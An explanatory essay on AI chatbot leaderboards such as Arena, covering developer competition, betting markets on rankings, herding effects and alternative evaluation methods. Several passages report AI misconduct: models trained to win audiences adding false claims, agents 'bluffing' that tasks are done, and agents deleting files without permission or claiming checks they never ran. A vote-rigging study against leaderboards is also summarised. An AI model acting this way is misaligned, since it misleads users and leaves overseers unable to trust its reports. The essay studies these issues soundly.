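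This theory assumes that a unit of effort produces the same improvement in any task. Raman and colleagues drop that assumption and find that the outcome depends on what each developer is good at. If two developers turn investment into ability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their strengths differ enough, they can specialize. In one example, each developer is four times as productive in one area as in the other, and their strong areas differ. Each invests only in its strong area, wins two-thirds of the battles there and loses two-thirds in the other. If a developer invested in its weak area, it would get back only half of what it put in.

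Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another of their examples, the two developers spend on entirely different inputs, but their models end up with almost the same balance of abilities because both developers are responding to the same voters.

### What Arena's records show

Raman and colleagues compared these possibilities with Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organizations. They used eight categories of request, including coding, math and creative writing. They took each developer's highest-rated model and measured how far its rating was above or below the level expected from the developer's overall strength and the category's average.

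There was no sign that all developers were converging on the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. On average, two developers' profiles were about as similar as randomly shuffled ones. Some developers did have similar profiles. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and longer conversations and relatively weak in coding and math, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests.

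Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above expectations in every quarter or below them in every quarter. Fewer than one such combination would be expected if each quarter were an independent coin toss, but this comparison exaggerates how surprising the result is, because the same model can remain a developer's best for months. The differences between categories grew at first and later shrank.

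Developers also tended to catch up in categories where they were behind. The researchers looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For every 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an extra 4.8 points there. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because a model whose rating in a category is too low by chance looks further behind than it is, and its successor then appears to have improved. The 4.8 figure is corrected for this. In a separate check on 116,257 battles, chance alone produced an apparent improvement of only about 1 point for every 10 points of deficit.

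This fits the idea that developers respond to competition, but other explanations are possible. Developers caught up most where their own models were weak, not where a rival was unusually strong. Weak areas may be easier to improve, and a developer could find them with its own tests. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the changes.

The clearest trend is crowding at the top of the ranking. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers used there, which gives more weight to those with larger shares, grew 2.7 times between January 2025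 and August 2026.

When models' scores are close together, a 20-point gain from a more pleasing manner moves a model past more rivals, even if voters care no more about manner than they did before.

### Models trained to win over an audience

The effort model assumes that pursuing appeal only takes resources away from quality. Pursuing appeal can also damage quality directly if the easiest way to win people over is to tell them something false. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

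For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked 1,024 new texts of each kind for claims that the source material didn't support.

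The table shows the results of the second method.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
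| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger by reporting relative increases. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the 14% rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches, from about 23 to 27, could easily be chance. The abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. Accuracy and approval don't always conflict, since Llama's social media posts became more accurate and also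 won more approval.

El and Zou checked one of the results with real people by showing them pairs of sales pitches and asking which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share predicted from the simulated buyers. For sales pitches, at least, a simulated audience seems to be a good guide to people's first reactions.

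The participants' choices may be a poor guide to what buyers do later. The participants weren't spending their own money, and a real buyer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check claims and punish invented ones, which might reduce the problem. They did not test the election and social media results on people.

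The results also depend on how the researchers described the simulated people. When they replaced the life stories with ages, incomes and other demographic details, the trained models still won more approval. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. But election disinformation didn't rise, and the average increase in social media disinformation fell from 71% to 9%.

Arena voters differ from shoppers in that most want help with a task and aren't being sold anything. They are most like shoppers when they can't check an answer. A tenant who reads about an invented housing law, for example, is in much the same position as a shopper who reads about an invented silicone case.

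### When competition favors usefulness

Competition for votes can also make chatbots more useful. In the effort model, even a developer that cares only about votes puts 80% of its effort into quality, because voters respond to quality most. If competition also raises its total effort by 25%, quality gets a full unit of effort again, and users get the appeal as well. Developers improve most in the categories where they trail, which is at least consistent with this, since those categories include coding and math, where pleasant wording can't correct a wrong answer.

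Many developers also sell to businesses, which can test a model on their own work. An insurer that uses a chatbot to sort claims can count the errors and has little reason to care about charm. Suppose a developer gives 70% of its attention to such customers, who value only quality, and 30% to arena voters. In the effort model, the weight of appeal drops from 0.5 to 0.15, and the best split is about 98% of effort on quality and 2% on appeal. Quality falls by only 1%, but the developer still gets 11 of the 20 rating points, because the first bit of appeal takes the least effort. If that is roughly right, a developer can do well in an arena without giving up much quality. However, the result depends on how quickly the returns to appeal diminish, which nobody has measured.

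Developers have said little in public about how they make this trade-off. The clearest statement comes from Meta's launch of Llama 4. According to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), Meta described the Maverick version it entered in the arena as "optimized for conversationality". The post says that researchers who compared the two versions found that the arena one used more emoji and gave longer, more polished answers.

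Meta may have released a different version because it thought people building on the model needed something other than good conversation. If so, it put users' needs ahead of arena rankings when choosing what to release, but not when choosing what to advertise.

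## How rankings steer buyers, investors and bettors

Once a ranking is public, people can choose a model because others rate it highly or because they expect others to adopt it. Arena's voters can't do this, because they don't learn which models they are judging until after they vote.

Some buyers use a ranking only for information. A property manager who wants a model to draft letters to tenants might try the top three and use the one that works best, whether or not anyone else uses it. Other buyers benefit from choosing what others choose, because a popular model has more add-on software and tutorials, and more job applicants already know it. Keynes wrote that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally", and choosing the top-ranked model is easy to defend if the project goes wrong.

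Investors have the strongest reason to think about other people's opinions. A shareholder in a private AI company usually makes money when later investors pay more for the shares. If those later investors look at rankings, even someone who thinks the votes are meaningless has reason to pay more for shares in a highly ranked company. This is the third degree of reasoning in Keynes's beauty contest, and in Morris and Shin's model it leads people to give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies.

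### Betting on Arena's ranking

The closest real case to Keynes's newspaper contest is a bet on the ranking itself. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%. Both run monthly markets on who will lead Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) compares the two sites' rules for December 2026.

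| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| A contract names | One model | One company |
| Time of the check on 31 December | 10 a.m., New York time | Noon, New York time |
| First criterion | Best rank the margins of error allow | Rank |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Higher score, more votes, earlier release | Higher score before rounding, alphabetical order of companies |
| Volume, August 2025 to October 2026 | $11.8 million | $202 million |

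The two volumes are not strictly comparable because Kalshi's figure counts every contract at its full $1 value, while Polymarket's is the total it reports for each market.

Kalshi's first criterion, listed as "Rank (UB)" in its contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, can put several models in first place. The highest-scoring model is always among them, since no rival's whole margin of error can lie above its own. The score then breaks the tie, so the highest-scoring model still ranks first.

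Polymarket's last tie-break is alphabetical order, regardless of quality or taste. Under the January 2026 rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, a tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google because G comes before X. The December rules, unlike those for January, mention unrounded scores, which makes an alphabetical result much less likely.

Each Kalshi contract names a single model, so a trader can pick the right company and still lose. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi finished first, so all of Kalshi's contracts paid nothing.

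The sums traded on each company are a poor guide to which one people expected to win. About half of the $29.0 million traded in the January market was on two long shots, the Chinese delivery company Meituan and the French developer Mistral, while contracts on Google, the eventual winner, accounted for $1.7 million. Traders can bet against a company as well as for it, and betting against a long shot earns a small, nearly certain return.

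Predicting the winner has usually been easy. On Polymarket, Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won in October. Someone who always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. By 24 November, when three Google models were near the top of the board, Google's contract for that month stood at 97.25 cents. Bettors profit by spotting a change of leader early or noticing that other traders have misunderstood something.

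### A bet against GPT-5

Both markets use the text leaderboard with style control removed, so they settle on voters' raw preferences, including any liking for bold text and long answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that, for 2025, Polymarket also offered a market on the style-controlled ranking, which Arena publishes by default. The choice of ranking can decide the winner, since style control moved some models dozens of places on the French arena.

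OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that the model's most advanced version took first place on Arena's leaderboard. Yet Google won that month's betting markets. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes how Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini, other bettors came to agree with him, and he cashed out within hours with a $10,000 profit. If he bought at a single price, he paid at most 31 cents per contract, because no contract can be worth more than $1.

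Raab doesn't explain what people had misread. It may have been style control, since according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, Polymarket's August market used the ranking without it.

A trader who holds a contract until the market settles only has to predict what voters like, which is the second degree. McCoy sold early, so his profit also depended on other traders changing their minds, which is the third. Keynes thought this kind of speculation could keep a share price away from its true value for years. A monthly market leaves less room for it, because contracts settle according to Arena's table within weeks, and voters don't change their votes to please traders.

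Kalshi also has a market on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench at the end of 2026. LiveBench ranks models by their scores on tests with known answers rather than by human votes. In August, traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of only 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. Having money at stake doesn't necessarily make the traders' forecast better than the panel's. Traders may have put too much weight on Anthropic's two-point lead at the time, or the panel may have put too little.

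### Inside information and rigged votes

Arena privately gives developers the scores of their unreleased models, so their employees can learn of a new leader before ordinary bettors do. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* lists another market on Arena scores, whose rules forbid trading by the staff of the organization that publishes the result and by anyone with important non-public information. Polymarket tightened its own rules in March 2026. It now bars bets based on stolen secrets or illegal tips, and bets by people who can influence the outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

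The best-known suspicious trades involved a release date rather than a rank. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The traders may have had inside information or guessed well.

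A bettor could also try to change the ranking by voting. Suppose a model has 4,000 votes, wins half its battles against opponents of similar strength, and trails the leader by 11 points. About 130 extra wins would close the gap. Casting those votes is difficult because the site chooses the models and hides their names. If the model appears in one battle out of 50, the bettor would need about 6,500 battles and would have to recognize the model each time it appeared. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that models could be recognized fairly easily, with more than 95% accuracy, and estimated that roughly a thousand votes could alter a ranking that lacked bot protection and other defenses. The test used an offline copy of the arena.

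There seems to be no public report of anyone rigging Arena's votes to win a bet. The rewards are modest on Kalshi, where the contract terms set a $25,000 "accountability level" for one trader's position in one model. Rigging is more tempting on Polymarket, where volumes are larger. Polymarket bans bettors who can influence the outcome. That would plainly cover someone who ran thousands of battles to win a bet, but it is less clear whether it covers a trader who occasionally votes.

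### Songs in parallel worlds

Bettors try to predict what will be popular, but popularity can also make something more popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with 14,341 people, most of them visitors to a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to from a list of 48 by little-known bands, rated the ones they heard and could download them for free. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

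All eight worlds began with no downloads, so each song had eight chances to become a hit under the same conditions. Showing download counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs, and different worlds had different hits. A song called "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in the group without download counts, came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs, as judged by the group without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

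Both effects were stronger when the page listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them in a grid. This matters for AI models because a leaderboard is also an ordered list.

In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking halfway through, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Some songs kept part of their false popularity, but the best ones gradually climbed back. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the top-ranked songs disappointed them.

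### A single early upvote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found a similar effect with a much smaller intervention. They randomly gave some new comments on a news site one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

The first reader to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first reader of an untouched comment. Comments with the extra upvote ended up with scores 25% higher on average. The extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers compensated with upvotes, so it had no lasting effect. The extra upvote had a clear effect on comments about politics, business and culture, but the researchers found no significant effect for economics or general news.

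An arena avoids this problem while it collects votes, because a voter can't see how earlier voters judged either model. The experiments apply more to people who read the published table and then choose a model to use.

### How a cascade starts

People may follow a crowd even when they have nothing to gain from agreeing with it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this an information cascade. It happens when people see what others chose before them but not why, and conclude that those choices are better evidence than their own information.

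Suppose buyers take turns choosing between models A and B. One model is better for all of them, and at first each is equally likely to be that model. Each buyer sees which model earlier buyers chose and runs a private test that identifies the better model 70% of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, buyers trust their own test.

The first two buyers' tests favor A, so both choose A. The third buyer's test favors B, but the first two choices point to two tests in favor of A, so A is still 70% likely to be better and the third buyer chooses it too. The fourth buyer learns nothing from that choice, because the third buyer would have chosen A whatever the test had shown. The fourth buyer is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later buyer. They all choose A, whatever their own tests show.

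The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49%. Otherwise they disagree, and the process in effect starts again. So the crowd has a 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%, chance of eventually settling on the worse model, whether there are a hundred buyers or a million. If 100 buyers had all reported their tests before anyone chose, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

Arena's votes are more like those separate reports than like the buyers' choices, which is a good reason to trust its ranking more than a chart of the most-used models. But separate votes don't help if voters share a taste that a buyer doesn't, or overlook the same mistakes.

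### When buyers test for themselves

A buyer of AI models can usually run more than one test. In the example, the first two choices give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, that A is better. If the third buyer runs ten independent tests and seven favor B, those tests give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that B is better. The buyer should then choose B, which ends the cascade.

Trying a model is cheap, and many services let customers switch between companies' models by changing a setting. A property manager could run a hundred old tenant letters through two models in an afternoon. A hundred comparisons are enough to detect a 60–40 preference, though not the 52–48 difference between models 15 rating points apart. But when two models are that close on the buyer's own work, choosing the worse one makes little difference.

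New models also arrive so often that an early lead has less time to grow than it did in the music experiment. A business can check a model's work more objectively than a listener can judge a song, for example by counting the mistakes in its letters to tenants.

Many people who use a chatbot at home never compare it with another. A large company may need months of security checks and contract negotiations to change supplier, so it may keep its first choice for a long time. Even careful buyers rarely test every model, and a ranking can determine which ones they try. A property manager may never find out that the model in 30th place is perfect for writing letters to tenants.

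### Does a higher rank bring customers or money?

People in the industry behave as if ranks matter. Meta advertised Maverick's arena score, and developers pay Arena for analyses of its votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* cites cases in which consumers, investors and technology companies treated arena rankings as a credible sign of quality. But none of this evidence measures how much business a higher rank brings.

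The usage data that Raman and colleagues collected from OpenRouter come closer. Among models the researchers could match to Arena's table, those within 150 rating points of the leader handled 70% of the text that passed through the service. Buyers may have followed the ranking, or they may have ignored it and picked good models through their own tests. The 150-point band is also so wide that a model at the bottom would win only 30% of its battles against the leader, so the 70% figure doesn't show that buyers care about the order of the top ten.

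Other evidence counts against the idea that buyers concentrate on the top-ranked model. OpenRouter's usage spread over more developers, and the effective number of models in use grew 2.4 times between January 2025 and August 2026. If people mainly chose what others chose, usage should have become more concentrated. The ranking may have become less useful for choosing as more models scored close to the top, or customers may have learned to use different models for different jobs. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though, because the service exists to make switching easy. It also chooses the model automatically for some requests.

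ChatGPT's popularity doesn't fit a simple link between rank and adoption. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the chatbot had 800 million weekly users, but Google won that month's Polymarket contest, and OpenAI won none of the 15 monthly contests up to October 2026. Habit, brand and being first evidently matter a great deal to adoption.

In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, Michael Luca (2011) estimated that an extra star on the review site Yelp raises a Seattle restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so Luca could compare restaurants that customers had rated almost the same but that displayed ratings half a star apart. The gain came from independent restaurants, while chains, which diners already knew, showed no effect. If AI models are similar, a good rank should help an unknown developer much more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

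A comparable study could use Arena's changes to its ranking method. When Arena adds a new correction, some models move up or down the table even though the models haven't changed. If usage of those models then moved in the same direction, and usage of unaffected models didn't, the change in rank would be the likely cause. No one appears to have published such a study.

The evidence that rankings steer investors is even weaker. Arena's valuation rose sharply during 2026, but that reflects what investors think of the business of ranking models, not whether a high rank makes a developer more valuable. A developer that releases a much better model is likely to gain votes, customers and investors together, so a rise in its valuation after it reaches first place doesn't show much about whether the ranking caused it.

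### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users don't want a higher-ranked model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. It had earlier withdrawn GPT-4o's April update for flattering people. Many users protested the removals even though GPT-5 was about to top the arena, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend.

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's qualities. About a week after the launch, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. Not all the complaints were about personality. Users had lost their choice of model without warning, and a fault on launch day made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

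The arena result is consistent with the protests, because Arena's voters compared single answers from models they couldn't identify, while the protesters missed a model they had talked to for months. Vote counts also don't reflect how strongly people feel. If nine people slightly prefer the new model and one is heartbroken to lose the old one, the new model wins 90% of the votes, but only the heartbroken person writes to the company.

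In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped the personality of its newer models. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because free users could no longer select it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

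Users campaigned again under the slogan "keep4o", signing petitions and flooding the live chat of a podcast during Altman's appearance. This time OpenAI retired the model on the planned date. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to harm themselves, so the warmth its admirers wanted back had also become a legal risk.

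## Ways to measure more than popularity

An arena vote records one person's first reaction to two answers. To learn more, an arena can change who judges and when, count something besides votes, or present its results differently. Arena has adopted several such changes since late 2025, and researchers have proposed others.

### Judges who know the subject

A tenant who doesn't know housing law is a poor judge of a letter that cites it. Checking the qualifications of millions of anonymous visitors would be impractical, so Arena selects prompts instead of voters. Its Arena Expert ranking, which Arena analyzed in December 2025, uses prompts that call for expertise. People who write such prompts often know enough to judge the answers, but the ranking can also include votes from students who paste in exam questions.

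In the Berkeley test of early 2024, experts ranked the models in the same order as voters did. But no two models in the test were nearly equal in strength, which is when voters' mistakes could change the order.

Expert rankings are also based on fewer votes, on average under 30 per pair of models in the data that Hays and colleagues used. With 30 votes on a pair, the estimated gap between the two models has a standard error of about 63 points, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place on the November text board. Battles with other models reduce this error.

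AI judges are cheaper than experts. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model an estimated rating while its votes accumulate. If Arena tunes the estimate to match later votes, AutoEval predicts average taste, like the second-degree entrant in Keynes's beauty contest, and will reproduce voters' mistakes along with their good judgments. AI judges are also biased toward their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. At that rate, a model whose answers people chose in 40% of battles would choose them in 68%.

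### Judging after the outcome

Even an expert who judges a letter requesting a boiler repair right away has to guess whether it will work. A chatbot can influence that guess by sounding certain. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a form of preference training in which raters see a simulation of what happens after the user follows the chatbot's advice before they score it. For example, the simulation might show a shopper buying the recommended product and finding out whether it has the promised feature.

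Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, with two common training techniques. It served users' real interests better than ordinary RLHF did, both in simulations and with human participants. They also argue that the simulated outcomes help even when they come from the chatbot's own model of the world, because the chatbot's sales talk no longer determines what the rater expects to happen. Unlike a penalty for agreement, the method doesn't need a flattery detector.

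It does need a simulator that predicts consequences correctly. If the simulator also treats the invented housing law as real, the simulated landlord will give in and the rater will reward the letter. An arena could avoid simulation by asking voters to come back a month later, but the few who returned might be mainly those who were very pleased or very angry. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly, so judging by outcomes adds luck that averages out only over many cases.

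### Counting facts as well as votes

Since July 2026, visitors to Arena's text and search boards have been able to switch on a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena fits one score per model to both the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality 25% of the weight by default.

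On factual accuracy, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are false. For example, if a tenant compares a letter that cites only an invented law with one that makes no checkable claims, the second wins on facts regardless of which the tenant prefers.

If factuality makes up 25% of the score and votes make up the rest, factuality can decide close contests. With only two models, one that wins 52% of the votes loses its lead if its factuality share is below 44%. But a model that wins 60% of the votes stays ahead unless its factuality share is below 20%.

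Arena has checked more than two million claims this way. On the text board, 87% were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim, but errors probably cluster in fewer answers. Claims about law and government, the tenant's subject, were the least accurate. Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual than others. When factual accuracy counts for more in the ranking, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models tend to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models tend to fall or hold steady.

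Scoring a response by the share of its claims that are true checks for errors directly, whereas style control adjusts for features that might hide them. But the score can rise without any error being corrected. A tenant's letter whose only checkable claim is an invented law scores close to zero. Adding nine true but obvious statements would raise the score to about 90%, even though the tenant would still be relying on a law that doesn't exist.

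### Measuring agents at work

In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out a job in steps using tools such as web search or a computer's command line. The ranking doesn't use pairwise votes. When a visitor asks for work such as a website, Arena assigns a model at random and records what happens. The model's score on each measure is its average result minus the average across all models. If users approve 62% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 55%, that model scores +7 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, a model can't score well just by attracting easier jobs.

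The first version of the ranking averaged five measures.

| Measure | What counts as a good result | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | User |
| Praise against complaint | The user's messages praise more than they complain | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | User |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few further commands after one fails | Computer |
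| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

With equal weights, users' reactions make up three-fifths of the result. The hallucination measure uses a narrow definition, so inventing a housing law while writing a report does not lower an agent's score on it. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week, so a model almost certainly sorts the praise from the complaints.

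These reactions are still better evidence than a vote after one answer, since a user who asked for a program may have run it before responding. But users can approve work they haven't checked. Arena found that agents sometimes present a job as finished when they have left part of it undone, which it calls "bluffing".

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of measures. It draws on more than a million sessions with 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet was slightly ahead, by 1,346 to 1,338. Fable's lead therefore comes from the other measures: praise against complaint, steerability and the reliability of its commands. Going by the June definitions, the first two depend on users' reactions. Arena also lists the cost of a typical task, which voters never see and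 which was $33.11 for Fable and $8.38 for Sonnet.

### Failures that users may miss

Arena's Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, measures whether agents behave as their users would want. It compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and models improved from one generation to the next. But leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

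A user who believes an agent's false report of a check will probably approve the task, so approval can't reveal this kind of failure. Finding it requires comparing the agent's report with its actions. Models average about 3,300 sessions each, so an AI judge would presumably have to make the comparison. The judge can read the whole record, which few users would do. But Arena's finding about self-preference is a reason to use judges from more than one company and have people check a sample of their verdicts.

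### Rankings that readers adjust

A novelist and a programmer may need different rankings even if every vote is sound. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena judgments from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI. It also introduced a tool that lets people select and weight the kinds of request that matter to them and see how the ranking changes.

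Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of coding battles and 45% of all others. If coding makes up 30% of the battles, A wins 49.5% overall and ranks just below B. A programmer who gives coding 80% of the weight will see A win 57%, while a novelist who gives it none will see A win 45%.

The tool can also leave out requests that reveal little. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, compared with 72.5% of all battles. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary, but a greeting gives voters little to judge except manner, so some of the votes may reflect a real preference for warmth. Greetings make up only about 1% of the data, so they can't change the overall ranking much.

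Ten practitioners tried the tool, and their comments suggest that it helped them read rankings more critically. The study was too small to show whether the tool would help them choose better models. Splitting the votes by topic also makes each topic's ratings less certain. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, so each of the 53 models has an average of about 13 battles per topic, and its rating has a standard error of nearly 100 points. Choosing weights changes the mix of requests but not the people who voted, and a developer could search for weights that put its own model first.

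Zilinskas and colleagues recommend a simpler display that lists each model's raw rank next to its rank after adjusting for presentation. Mistral Small 2603, for example, ranks 9th on raw votes but 33rd after adjusting for formatting. They offer the two ranks to show how much the result depends on the adjustment, without declaring either correct. The drawback is that developers can advertise whichever rank is better.

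### Ratings that repetition can't inflate

In an ordinary arena ranking, the requests that people repeat most have the most influence. Suppose model A always wins on a coding request and model B always wins on a writing request. If each request is used in one battle, the models tie. If visitors then submit nine near-copies of the coding request, A wins ten of the eleven battles and leads by 400 rating points, although neither model has changed.

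*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a game for three players. One player picks a request, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king gains up to one point if a judge prefers the king's answer and loses up to one if the judge prefers the rebel's. The rebel's payoff is the reverse, except that the rebel loses a point for picking the same model as the king. The player who picks the request earns more when the judge's preference is stronger, so they look for requests that separate the models.

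The researchers then calculate an equilibrium, in which each player usually has a mixture of choices. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always picking that model while the other two players kept to their mixtures. A model rates highly if it performs well against strong rivals on revealing requests, regardless of how often people submit them.

Such games can have many equilibria, so the researchers need a rule for selecting one. The usual rules are sensitive to copies because they start by spreading a player's choices evenly over the available options. With options A and B, each gets half, but a second copy of B would raise B's combined share to two-thirds. Liu and colleagues designed a rule that treats options as copies if they always produce the same results, so A keeps its half. In principle, this protects against duplicate models as well as duplicate requests,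 and developers don't have to rank their own entries as they do in You-Rank-We-Rank. With real votes, though, two copies would get slightly different results by chance, so the arena would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as one.

Liu and colleagues simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialized in the skill most common among the requests. Under the game's ratings, the models continued to improve across different skills. The researchers also applied the method to 17 real models and 500 difficult requests, but a Gemini model, rather than human voters, supplied the preferences. They warn that Gemini may have favored its own answers.

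Repetition isn't always a flaw in the data. If a third of visitors want help with code, a ranking for the general public should arguably reflect that. The game's ratings are also harder to interpret, because they don't translate directly into win rates.

### The case for keeping votes

Many requests have no reference answer. For example, the best letter to a landlord depends on the landlord, the tenant and how much goodwill is left between them, which the tenant knows but a fixed test doesn't include. Arena points out that a model could be perfectly factual by refusing to say anything useful, so its combined ranking still gives votes most of the weight.

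Satisfaction is also part of quality. An accurate explanation is of little use to a reader who can't follow it, and a blunt letter may be useless to a tenant who has to keep living in the building. Arena similarly argues that style is a legitimate part of communicating with people.

Developers can train models to score well on fixed tests, as Singh and colleagues' experiment with ArenaHard showed. They can also train for votes, but an arena's visitors keep bringing new requests.

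People also seem to vote on substance when they can see whether something works. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, and people's preferences depended mainly on correctness. They also favored agents that interacted well with them and corrected their own mistakes. The resulting ranking differed strikingly from the ranking on fixed benchmarks. Since the votes depended mostly on correctness, charm probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

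An experiment that Arena published in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. Its researchers had AI agents test applications by using them, then trained a model with those tests, not votes, as the only source of reward. The model still gained 50 rating points, enough to win 57% of battles against a previously equal rival.
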